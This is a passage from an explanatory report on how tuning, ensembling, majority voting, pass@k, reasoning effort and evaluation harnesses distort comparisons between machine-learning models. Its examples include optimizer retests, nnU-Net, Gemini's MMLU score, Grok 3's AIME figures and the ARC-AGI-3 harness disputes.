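A small budget therefore puts Muon at a disadvantage. Someone with time for only one trial might reasonably prefer AdamW. Akhtar and colleagues caution that the figures depend on the settings they happened to include, and that equal numbers of candidates don't guarantee equal coverage of the possibilities.

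Both sides also need to tune for the same goal. Dahl and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with AdamW for 233,333 steps and again for 186,666. The typical error was 22.6% after the longer run and 22.7% after the shorter one. Researchers who want the lowest error will tend to publish something like the longer run. If the inventors of a new optimizer then match that error in 20% fewer steps, they seem to have made training faster, even though AdamW can reach nearly the same error in that many steps.

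### Why weak baselines are common

Dahl and colleagues argue that strong baselines are far too hard to obtain. Researchers who propose a new training algorithm also control the baselines, and they can weaken one by accident, for example by using a learning-rate schedule (which sets the size of each update over the course of training) that happens to suit the new algorithm. Careless experiments take the least work and tend to produce the most impressive results, so even honest researchers will publish too many large gains.

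Some reported gains in computer vision have disappeared when methods were retested under equal conditions. Mucsányi and colleagues describe how newer loss functions for image classifiers appeared to beat ordinary cross-entropy, which had been left at default settings. Once cross-entropy was tuned like the others, their advantage was gone. Similarly, five methods from 2017 to 2019 for locating objects with a network trained only on image labels had generally reported better results than CAM, a simple method from 2016. In a retest under equal conditions, CAM had the highest average, 61.2, and the newer methods scored between 59.2 and 60.9. Mucsányi and colleagues add that a paper can truthfully report a hyperparameter search without mentioning that the search range was tiny.

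As a remedy, Dahl and colleagues propose AlgoPerf, a contest in which the inventors of each algorithm are responsible for tuning it. Entrants submit a training algorithm and the range of settings to search, and the organisers treat both as parts of the method. The score depends on how quickly the algorithm reaches a target accuracy on eight tasks with fixed hardware. In the main division, each entry gets five trials per task and the fastest counts. The organisers repeat this five times and take the median. An algorithm that fails on a slightly modified version of a task also loses its score on the original, which discourages entrants from tailoring algorithms to the published tasks.

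Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, report the results of the first contest. Only five entries in the main division beat the organisers' baseline, a carefully tuned variant of AdamW called NadamW. The winner, based on an optimizer called Shampoo, trained about 28% faster on average. In a second division, where algorithms ran without outside tuning, only one entry beat the baseline, by about 8%.

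These gains are more credible than most, but no entry reached every target, and the averages count each missed target as if the algorithm had reached it exactly at the time limit. Scoring the contest also took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight graphics processors each, which is more computing than most research groups could devote to a comparison of their own.

### Medical imaging

Researchers in medical segmentation can get a well-configured baseline from nnU-Net, which has been available since 2018 and automatically adapts a U-Net and its training recipe to each new dataset. Isensee and colleagues found that many later papers claimed to beat the U-Net without testing against nnU-Net or any other well-configured baseline. Some compared a new network that used extra data or pretraining with a baseline that had neither. Others cited leaderboard scores that came from combining 20 copies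 of their model.

Isensee and colleagues trained 19 systems on six datasets for their own benchmark, running each system on a single graphics processor with 40 GB of memory. The four Transformer-based networks they ran in the nnU-Net software had average scores between 83.0 and 85.8, compared with 86.8 for the original nnU-Net. However, two of the four beat the original on a dataset of heart scans.

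One newer architecture, a modernised convolutional network called MedNeXt, did come out ahead. The smaller of its two versions averaged 88.1, 1.3 points more than the original nnU-Net, but it trained for 68 hours compared with nnU-Net's 9. An enlarged nnU-Net that trained for 66 hours averaged 87.6, which reduces MedNeXt's lead to about half a point. Isensee and colleagues suspect that part of the remaining gap comes from the resolution at which MedNeXt processes the scans.

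The study is stronger evidence that the published comparisons were weak than that Transformers are inferior. Isensee led the development of nnU-Net, and its software may well suit U-Nets best. The researchers used each method's default or automatic configuration and lowered the learning rate only where training failed, so every method got little tuning, but not necessarily the same amount. They also trained nearly every network from scratch and acknowledge that Transformers may do better with more data or pretraining.

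Whether a half-point difference is meaningful depends on the dataset. Isensee and colleagues divided the variation between methods by the variation of a single method across splits of the data. On BTCV, a set of 30 abdominal scans, the ratio was below one, so the noise may exceed the real differences. Several papers had relied on BTCV for at least half of their evidence.

### Retesting faster optimizers

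The largest recent dispute about tuning concerns optimizers for language models. AdamW has been the standard choice for years, although a series of papers have claimed that alternatives train 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimizer, they adjusted one setting at a time until no further change helped, and repeated this for several model sizes and amounts of data.

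Wen and colleagues define speedup as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer needed. Many earlier papers had copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3. For a model with 100 million parameters, they made AdamW up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate, a gain as large as most claimed for the new optimizers.

Copying settings from one optimizer to another doesn't make a comparison fair either. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, although the two optimizers are fairly similar. The loss curves of two optimizers can also cross late in training, so Wen and colleagues recommend comparing only finished runs.

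No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and SOAP, work with whole matrices of parameters, and their speedup fell to about 1.1 times for the largest model. At that size, Muon still had a lower loss than AdamW but no longer had a higher average score on ten benchmarks (66.98 for Muon, 67.15 for AdamW).

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), Qiu, Chen and colleagues dispute that the speedup declines as models grow. Nobody can tune a large model thoroughly, so researchers find good settings on a small one and scale them up by a rule. Qiu and colleagues derived a separate learning-rate rule for each optimizer. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo remained about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled Muon's settings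 by a rule that works for AdamW, Muon's speedup over AdamW fell below 1.1 times at the largest size.

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Wen and colleagues, up to about 0.5 billion parameters | Wen and colleagues, 1.2 billion | Qiu and colleagues, up to 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2× | about 1.3× | about 1.1× | about 1.4× |
| SOAP | 1.4× | about 1.3× | about 1.1× | about 1.4× |
| MARS | 2× | below 1.2× | not tested | not tested |
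| Sophia | 2× | not significant | not tested | not tested |

SOAP's developers had tuned their baseline separately, and their claim held up best.

The dispute is about whether Muon had good settings at the largest size. Wen and colleagues scaled each optimizer's settings separately, using a formula fitted to the smaller models, but they checked the formula with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW. Small errors matter because loss falls slowly as computation increases. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to 40% more or less computation, so a setting that made Muon's loss just over 1% worse could account for the whole difference between 1.4 and 1.1.

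Qiu and colleagues checked their settings more evenly. For all four optimizers, they doubled and halved the learning rate and weight decay on the larger models and found no improvement. Their result is therefore the more convincing of the two at this scale, though they used smaller batches and didn't count the optimizer's own calculations when measuring compute.

Later evidence from much larger models also favours the new optimizers. Wen and colleagues had extrapolated that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that both SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens. To make the comparison fair, the paper matched the typical update size across optimizers so that the learning rate could be transferred. Qiu and colleagues consider this way of scaling Muon's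 learning rate incorrect. If they are right, Muon's real advantage could be larger than the paper reports.

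## Repeated predictions, voting and reasoning effort

A model's makers can raise its benchmark score after training, without changing its parameters, by having it answer more than once or reason for longer. These inference-time enhancements are easier to compare fairly than training choices, because an evaluator can often apply them to the baseline too. But readers can easily overlook them, since a table may give one score per model and mention the number of attempts only in a footnote.

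### Averaging over altered copies of an image

Image classifiers have used repeated predictions for a long time. AlexNet, the network behind the ImageNet boom of 2012, averaged its predictions over ten versions of each test image: five crops and their mirror images. This is test-time augmentation. The program makes M altered copies of the image x, runs the same network on each, averages the scores for each category y, and picks the category with the highest average:

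average score(y) = (1/M) · Σ s(y | aₘ(x))

Here aₘ is the m-th alteration and s is the network's score for a category.

Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2021), in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, measured the effect with 30 copies of each image, one for every combination of two flips, five crops and three levels of zoom. On ImageNet, plain averaging improved all four networks they tested:

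| Network | One prediction | Average of 30 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.37% | 71.02% | 1.65 |
| InceptionV3 | 69.66% | 72.45% | 2.79 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.38% | 72.69% | 1.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.78% | 76.91% | 1.13 |

A gain of one to three points is larger than many differences between architectures, and its size varies between networks. MobileNetV2 leads InceptionV3 by 1.7 points when each makes one prediction, but by only 0.2 when each makes 30.

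Even with the net gain, a little over a third of the labels that changed for ResNet-18 became wrong. Shanmugam and colleagues trace many of these errors to the crops, which favour small or off-centre objects. For example, one picture's label changes from "palace" to "dome". Zooming in also removes information about size, which helps distinguish a leatherback turtle from a terrapin. Someone who cares about particular categories could therefore be worse off despite the higher average.

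Their remedy is to learn a weight for each altered copy, in some cases separately for every category. On Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs, this raised MobileNetV2 from 90.28% to 92.62%, whereas plain averaging reached only 90.47%. But learning the weights requires labelled images, which the researchers took from the benchmark's test set, scoring on the rest. Plain averaging needs no labels, so the two-point difference may partly reflect extra data. A fairer baseline would use the same labels to adjust the network's category scores without any altered copies.

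### Ensembles of separately trained models

An ensemble combines the scores that several trained networks give the same input. This works best when the networks make different mistakes, because the other networks' scores can then outweigh one network's error. Unlike test-time augmentation, an ensemble multiplies the compute needed for training as well as for prediction. RoBERTa's entry on the GLUE leaderboard was an ensemble.

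TabArena, a leaderboard launched in 2025 for models that make predictions from tables of data, ranks methods separately with default settings, after tuning, and after tuning plus ensembling, which combines several differently tuned versions of the same method. The distinction matters in the long-running debate over whether neural networks have caught up with gradient-boosted trees, an older technique that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. TabArena found that the networks had caught up when they had larger time budgets and ensembling. Reporting only default scores would hide this result, and comparing an ensemble of networks with a single gradient-boosted model would exaggerate it.

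### Voting over several answers

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Majority voting makes use of this. The model answers k times, a program extracts the final answer from each attempt, and the most common answer counts as the model's only answer:

vote = the answer a that maximises Σ 1[yᵢ = a]

where yᵢ is the answer from attempt i, and 1[yᵢ = a] is 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise. Developers write this as maj@k or cons@k, short for "consensus". Pass@k, despite the similar label, counts a question as solved if any of the k attempts is right.

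Suppose that every question has two possible answers, and that each independent attempt is right with probability p. For an odd number of attempts, the two scores are

maj@k = Σ C(k, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than k/2

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j attempts out of k. With p = 0.6 and five attempts, the vote is right whenever three, four or five attempts are:

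10 · 0.6³ · 0.4² + 5 · 0.6⁴ · 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

At least one of the five attempts is right with probability 1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.990. The same model scores 60% on one try, 68% by majority vote over five tries, and 99% if one correct answer among the five is enough.

These figures apply to a model that has the same chance of answering every question correctly. The next table compares three imaginary models that all average 60% on a single attempt. Its last column gives the probability that all five attempts are right, often written pass^k, which matters when a model must be reliable.

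| Model | One attempt | Vote of five | Any of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time on every question | 60% | 68% | 99% | 8% |
| Always right on 60% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Always right on a third of questions, right 40% of the time on the rest | 60% | 54% | 95% | 34% |

The second model gains nothing from repetition because its attempts never differ. Voting makes the third model worse because its more common answer is wrong on most questions. As the number of votes grows, the score levels off at the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is right.

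Voting works better on questions with many possible answers. If the wrong answers are scattered, the right one can win with well under half of the votes. The AIME mathematics competition is well suited to voting because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

### Attempts that only the answer key can choose

A user can run a majority vote because it requires only the model's own answers, whereas pass@k requires somebody to know which attempt is right. On two-option questions, random guessing would score 50% with a majority vote of five and 97% on pass@5.

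| Measure | What counts as success | Does choosing the answer require the key? |
|---|---|---|
| avg@k | Each attempt counts separately, and the score is the share that are right | No, nothing is chosen |
| maj@k or cons@k | The most common answer is right | No |
| Best-of-k with a checker | The attempt that the checker selects is right | No |
| pass@k | At least one attempt is right | Yes |

The checker in the third row may be a set of software tests, a second model that rates answers, or a program that verifies mathematical proofs. If the checker never makes a mistake and the user has it too, best-of-k equals pass@k, and that high score fairly describes what the user gets. Proof checkers come close to this, but software tests are less reliable because wrong code can pass them. Customer-service agents like those on tau2-bench may have no checker, in which case users can't get the pass@4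 scores in practice.

Evaluators also often collect many attempts to measure single-attempt performance more precisely. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) does this on another mathematics competition, HMMT, with 16 attempts at each of 60 problems. Its avg@16 is the share of all 960 responses that were correct, and its pass@16 is the share of problems solved at least once. Unlike pass@16, avg@16 gives the model no advantage from the extra attempts, so evaluators can fairly compare it with another model's average over four attempts, although the four-attempt average is noisier.

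An evaluator who has n attempts at a question, c of them right, can also estimate pass@k for any k up to n:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

For each question, pass@k is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one right answer. With 3 right answers in 10 attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The benchmark score is the average over all questions. If a report published the number of attempts (n) and of right answers (c) for every question, readers could work out avg@k and pass@k themselves. To work out the result of a vote, they would also need to know what the wrong answers were.

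### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 in 2023

Google's technical report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), reported that Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, using 32 samples per question. This was above the 89.8% that MMLU's creators give for human experts and the previous record of 86.4%, which GPT-4 set with one answer per question.

The procedure was more elaborate than a vote. Ultra wrote out its reasoning and answered 32 times. If enough of the samples agreed, the program took their answer. If not, it discarded them all and used the answer that the model considered most likely without any reasoning. Google chose the threshold for "enough" on a separate validation set, so this is a procedure that a user could run. The report gives the results for each stage:

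| Condition | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, with five worked examples in the prompt | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 samples, no threshold | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| 32 samples with the threshold | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 led Ultra by 2.7 points with one answer and by 2.3 with 32 samples. Ultra moved ahead only with the threshold, which added five points to its score and none to GPT-4's. Presumably Ultra's direct answers were often right on the questions where its reasoned answers disagreed with each other, but the scores can't show why the two models differed so much in this respect.

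The main results table gives both scores for both models, so Google reported Ultra's results with and without the repeated sampling and threshold. The claim that Ultra was the best system on MMLU is fair if the 32 samples and the threshold are stated with it. A developer who planned to ask each question once would have done better with GPT-4.

The comparison on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, is less balanced. Ultra scored 94.4% by voting over 32 samples. In its text, *Gemini* compares this with an earlier 92% from "the same prompting technique", but its table lists the 92% as GPT-4 with fine-tuning and five worked examples, with no mention of a vote. The table also gives no single-answer score for Ultra, so the size of the like-for-like gap is unknown.

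### Grok 3's 64 samples

A similar comparison caused a public argument in February 2025, when xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) announced a score of 93.3% on that month's AIME. The announcement stated that this was a consensus of 64 samples. According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, people compared the result with the score of OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort, which came from single attempts, and an OpenAI employee objected. xAI had published single-attempt scores as well:

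| Model, AIME 2025 | Single attempt | Vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.7% | Not given |

Grok 3 leads o3-mini by 6.6 points in the one-sided comparison but trails it by 9.4 points on single attempts. The order of xAI's two models also depends on whether voting is used, because voting added 16 points to Grok 3 and about 9 to the mini version. Grok 3's answers apparently varied more between attempts on this test, but its most common answer was more often correct than the mini version's.

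LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* quotes the reply of Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI: "We just used the same method you guys used". OpenAI had published a chart that mixed the two kinds of score, but Data Phoenix points out that the chart gave the 64 samples to the older model, o1, and showed o3-mini beating it with one attempt. xAI had instead given the 64 samples to its new model. Giving extra samples only to the baseline makes it harder for the new model to win, so a win is stronger evidence of improvement.

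The corrected order is also fairly uncertain. The o3-mini score comes from *MathArena* (2025), which tested models on recent competitions with four attempts per problem. This competition had only 30 problems, so the 95% interval for o3-mini is wide, at 86.67% plus or minus 6.1 points. *MathArena* measured Grok 3 mini at 81.67% plus or minus 6.9, close to xAI's own figure. The five-point gap between the two models equals one and a half problems. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that, without voting, Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini (high) on the previous year's AIME, the science questions of GPQA and the programming problems of LiveCodeBench.

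The missing score for o3-mini with 64 samples would have settled the matter. A gain of seven points from voting would have been enough to match Grok 3's headline score.

xAI's next model came with more of the intermediate results. Scientific American gives three scores for Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines: 25.4% for the model alone, 38.6% with tools, and 44.4% with several agents working on each question. The package with multiple agents cost $300 a month and the regular version $30, so a subscriber could at least see which score belonged to which product.

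### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models raise their scores within a single attempt by writing out intermediate steps before answering. Each new word depends on everything written so far, so the model can break a problem into parts, check a result and start again. Most providers let users choose the reasoning effort from labels such as "low", "medium" and "high".

The reasoning-effort setting can affect a score more than the choice of model. In *MathArena*'s AIME 2025 results, o3-mini scored 48.33% at low effort, 76.67% at medium and 86.67% at high. Its single-attempt score at medium effort was almost the same as Grok 3's, so the dispute over Grok 3 would have looked different if people had used that setting for the comparison.

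Competition mathematics rewards long reasoning more than most tasks do. Garre, Mutty and colleagues (2026), in *Chartography*, tested models on 100 professional charts, such as survival curves and wind maps, with 20 attempts at each and no tools. They ran twelve models at both their default effort and a higher setting. Eleven scored higher with more effort, and the median gain was 4.5 points. The range was wide:

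| Model | Default effort | Higher effort | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 29.6% | 15.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.4% | 31.4% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.5% | 45.0% | 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 29.5% | 34.8% | 5.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 23.6% | 24.4% | 0.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 17.3% | 16.7% | −0.6 |

Muse Spark 1.1 beats GPT-5.4 by 9.5 points at default effort but loses by 5.2 at higher effort. Neither comparison is strictly like-for-like, because "default" and "higher" don't mean the same amount of reasoning at every company. The higher setting was variously called "high", "xHigh", "max" or "adaptive/max". GPT-5.4's large gain may reflect a low default as much as the value of reasoning.

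Garre and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the small gains. Many failures begin with a misread value on the chart, and a model that reasons for longer often keeps reasoning from that value without looking at the chart again. Garre and colleagues also ask developers of systems with tools to publish results without tools as well as with them. Their 95% intervals, around one point either way, are too narrow to include the variation from which 100 charts happened to be in the test, so the smallest gains in the table are doubtful.

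### Unequal menus of effort

Companies also offer different numbers of reasoning-effort levels. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had models pick the right dictionary sense from a list for each of 4,861 words in context. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have four effort levels, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stops at "high". A leaderboard that takes each model's best result therefore lets some models reason at a level that others don't have.

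| Effort | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | Grok 4.3 | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95.0% | 94.6% | 93.7% | 93.1% | 77.0% |
| Medium | 95.2% | 94.4% | 93.6% | 93.1% | 83.6% |
| High | 95.2% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 92.9% | 84.3% |
| Extra high | 95.6% | – | 94.6% | – | – |

In this case, the extra effort level didn't change the ranking of GPT-5.5, Gemini and Opus, which finish in the same order at "high" as at their best settings. More reasoning effort added over seven points to the score of GPT-5 Nano, the weakest model, and almost nothing to the scores of models already near 95%. For GPT-5.5, gaining the last half-point or so roughly doubled the price per item compared with low effort.

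Philippov and colleagues recommend comparing models only at the same effort level. That is better than mixing levels, but it relies on company labels, and "high" at OpenAI may not involve as much reasoning as "high" at Google. Reporting the tokens used at each level would make the comparison more reliable. Taking each model's best result also favors models with more effort levels. Many of the differences between levels are small enough to be chance, so a model with four levels has one more opportunity for a lucky result than a model with three.

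### When voting and effort add nothing

More computation doesn't always help. In *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026), agents sorted scattered records, such as meeting notes and excerpts from design proposals, into folders. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the result matches the original source's organisation. The researchers ran one system, GPT-5.6 Terra in OpenAI's Codex harness, three times on all 150 tasks and once more at high effort.

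Folder structures are too complicated for an ordinary vote because two runs rarely produce identical ones. Ou and colleagues tried two substitutes. The first picks the run most similar to the other two. The second compares which records the runs placed together and builds a new set of folders from the placements that at least two of the three runs agree on. For comparison, they also used the reference answers to pick the best of the three runs for each task.

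| Procedure | Score | Change | Needs the answer key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three ordinary runs | 64.3 | | No |
| Run most similar to the other two | 64.1 | −0.2 | No |
| Majority vote on placements | 64.8 | +0.5 | No |
| Best run for each task | 68.8 | +4.5 | Yes |
| One run at high effort | 63.3 | −1.0 | No |

The 95% interval for high effort is −3.0 to +0.7, so high effort may have made no difference. Voting gained half a point but used three times as many tokens. The gain came from the meeting notes, where the vote scored about two points above the average run. On issue-tracker threads, it scored slightly below the average run. Three runs of a single system are too few to conclude that voting is useless for this kind of work, but these results give no reason to use it.

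The 4.5 points gained by using the answer key to choose the best of three runs come almost entirely from variation between runs, though they are easy to misread as hidden ability. Scores on individual tasks differed by 5.9 points on average between two identical runs. If three scores are evenly spread around their middle value, the highest exceeds their average by three quarters of the typical difference between two of them, which here is 4.4 points. To obtain any of this gain, a user would need a way to recognise the better run without the reference answers, and the two procedures that attempted something like this gained at most half a point. If the 68.8 were published without its label, GPT-5.6 Terra would appear to be ahead of Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 66.3 in the same harness with one run per task.

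## Harnesses and tools around language models

A language model takes in text and produces text. Other software has to carry out any action, such as pressing a key in a game, running a program or reopening an earlier file. In a benchmark, that software is the harness, and its design can change a score more than voting or reasoning effort usually does.

### What happens between model and test

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, makes a good example because the task is simple. The model plays puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and nobody tells it the rules or the goal. One turn goes roughly like this:

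1. The harness converts the current picture of the game into text.
2. It puts together the model's input: a short instruction, the new picture, and whatever it has kept from earlier turns.
3. The model reasons and then replies.
4. The harness finds the chosen action in the reply, such as a key press or a click on a cell, and passes it to the game.
5. It stores part of the exchange for the next turn and discards the rest.

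Harnesses for other tests often include tools, such as a command line or a search engine. The model writes a command, and the harness runs it and returns the output. Anthropic also uses the term "evaluation harness" for the software that supplies the tasks, records each run and grades the result.

Step 5 matters a great deal on ARC-AGI-3 because of the scoring. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the score for a completed level is

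level score = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions that a good but not exceptional human player needed and a is the number the model used. There is a cap slightly above 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all games. If the harness discards what the model has worked out, the model may waste actions rediscovering it, and squaring the ratio makes that waste expensive.

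### The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best official score was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, which surprised the company because the model had done well at other games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to two features of the official harness. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

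OpenAI replaced both features with settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning between turns, and the other, compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the 25 public games, Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

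OpenAI's comparison with a rival was less sound. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the company compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But the 30.2% was an official score, which ARC Prize measures on a separate set of hidden games. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, so the two sets aren't interchangeable. ARC Prize described the public games as easier in the April version of its benchmark paper, but now describes them as harder in its *Official Testing Policy*.

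The official comparison may have been uneven too. According to The Decoder, the dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, replied that harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format were not allowed, but general API settings available to every customer were acceptable. He granted that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", which he could accept if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

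### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC Prize put this into practice in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It ran the model on the hidden games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same minimal interface for every company's models, and it carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write in its replies. The Provider Adapter harness adds the company's own features for managing long conversations, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize published the results for every level of reasoning effort (costs rounded to the nearest $100):

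| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Gain from adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
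| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The effect of the harness depends heavily on reasoning effort. The adapter adds 36 points at the highest effort setting and over 80 at "low". Across effort settings, scores vary by 45 points with the Standard harness but by only three with the adapter. Astra scored higher with the adapter and no private reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum private reasoning.

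With the Standard harness, "low" effort scored half as much as "none". This may be because the harness deletes private reasoning but keeps the whole visible reply. A model that reasons only in its reply would then retain more of its reasoning than one that reasons briefly in private. ARC Prize runs each test only once, though, so some of the difference could be chance.

The adapter also saved time and money. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort level, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens, and ARC Prize found that runs with the adapter were about 3.7 times as fast. All 12 runs in the table cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

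Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a score from the Standard harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out the mismatch and acknowledges that the same news site had printed the comparison at launch. The 92-point gap divides in the same way as the invented example at the start of the report:

99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2

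About 55 points came from the new model in the Standard harness and 37 from Astra's change of harness. Constantin's headline goes too far in the other direction, since the new model accounts for more than half of the gap. These figures can't be used to calculate Sol's lead or deficit with the adapter on the hidden games, because OpenAI's 38.3% came from the public games.

### The case for each harness

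ARC Prize decided to publish both results from then on, each labeled, because the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness is meant to compare models under the same conditions. Models from small and large companies get the same interface, so no company can pull ahead by writing better software around its model. The conditions are also closer to those of the human testers, who had no code interpreter or scratch pad. ARC Prize believes that a future AI with general, human-level intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

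The argument for the adapter is that it shows what customers get. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning during a long task, and its products work that way, so deleting the reasoning after every move tests the model in conditions its users rarely meet. A shared interface can also disadvantage some models more than others, since deleting the reasoning hurts a model trained to plan in its hidden reasoning more than one that writes its plans into its replies. Verma's limit of eight tokens per answer was a more extreme case of the same problem.

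Both arguments are valid, but they support different claims. Scores from the Standard harness support a claim about the models, though only when they are used through that minimal interface, while adapter scores from two companies support a claim about the companies' systems.

By November, OpenAI's newest model had reached the maximum. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives these results:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
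|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had given a slightly lower figure for Fable 5.2, 79%. By either figure, Fable leads Astra with the Standard harness, but a reader who saw only each model's best score would put Astra first by about 20 points. The minimal interface also remains useful because it separates the models more clearly. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points with the Standard harness but by only 2.5 with the adapter, because both models score close to the maximum with the adapter.

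### Harnesses built for the test

Retained reasoning helps with any long task. A harness can also contain strategies for one benchmark, in which case part of the score is due to the people who wrote the harness. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves recorded from human players.

According to the benchmark paper, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses, showed them only three of the public games, and tested the harnesses on the rest. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

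The paper concludes that gains on games the designers have seen don't carry over to unfamiliar ones. These two results are weaker evidence for that than they look, because TR87 isn't one of the three games the paper names as the researchers' targets. They do show that a harness can be nearly perfect for one game and useless for another, so an average over familiar games may be a poor guide to performance on new ones.

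Some developers have nonetheless reported nearly perfect scores on the public games with specialised harnesses. Schema, for example, has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report 98.98% with two Claude models. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on every game, then reran games with scores below 80 using the stronger Claude Fable 5 and kept the higher result. Choosing which games to rerun and which result to keep requires knowing the scores, as pass@k does.

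Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness with more ordinary tools, such as a command line and file search. It credits the harness with the difference between Claude Opus 5's score of 99.95% on 25 games and the model's official 30.16%. But the official score came from hidden games, so the two results differ in the games used as well as the harness.

*Schema* (2026) uses a better design. It compares the Schema harness with two others on the same games and models: the official basic harness, and the model's ordinary coding harness, which can run programs and keep notes. The difference between the basic and coding harnesses measures the value of general tools, and the difference between the coding harness and Schema measures what the specialised design adds.

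Specialised systems also compete in a separate contest, where teams may design any harness but must run it offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that the 2026 winner scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. Frieder attributes the result to many design, inference and training choices together, so the score describes the whole system and gives little evidence about any one component.

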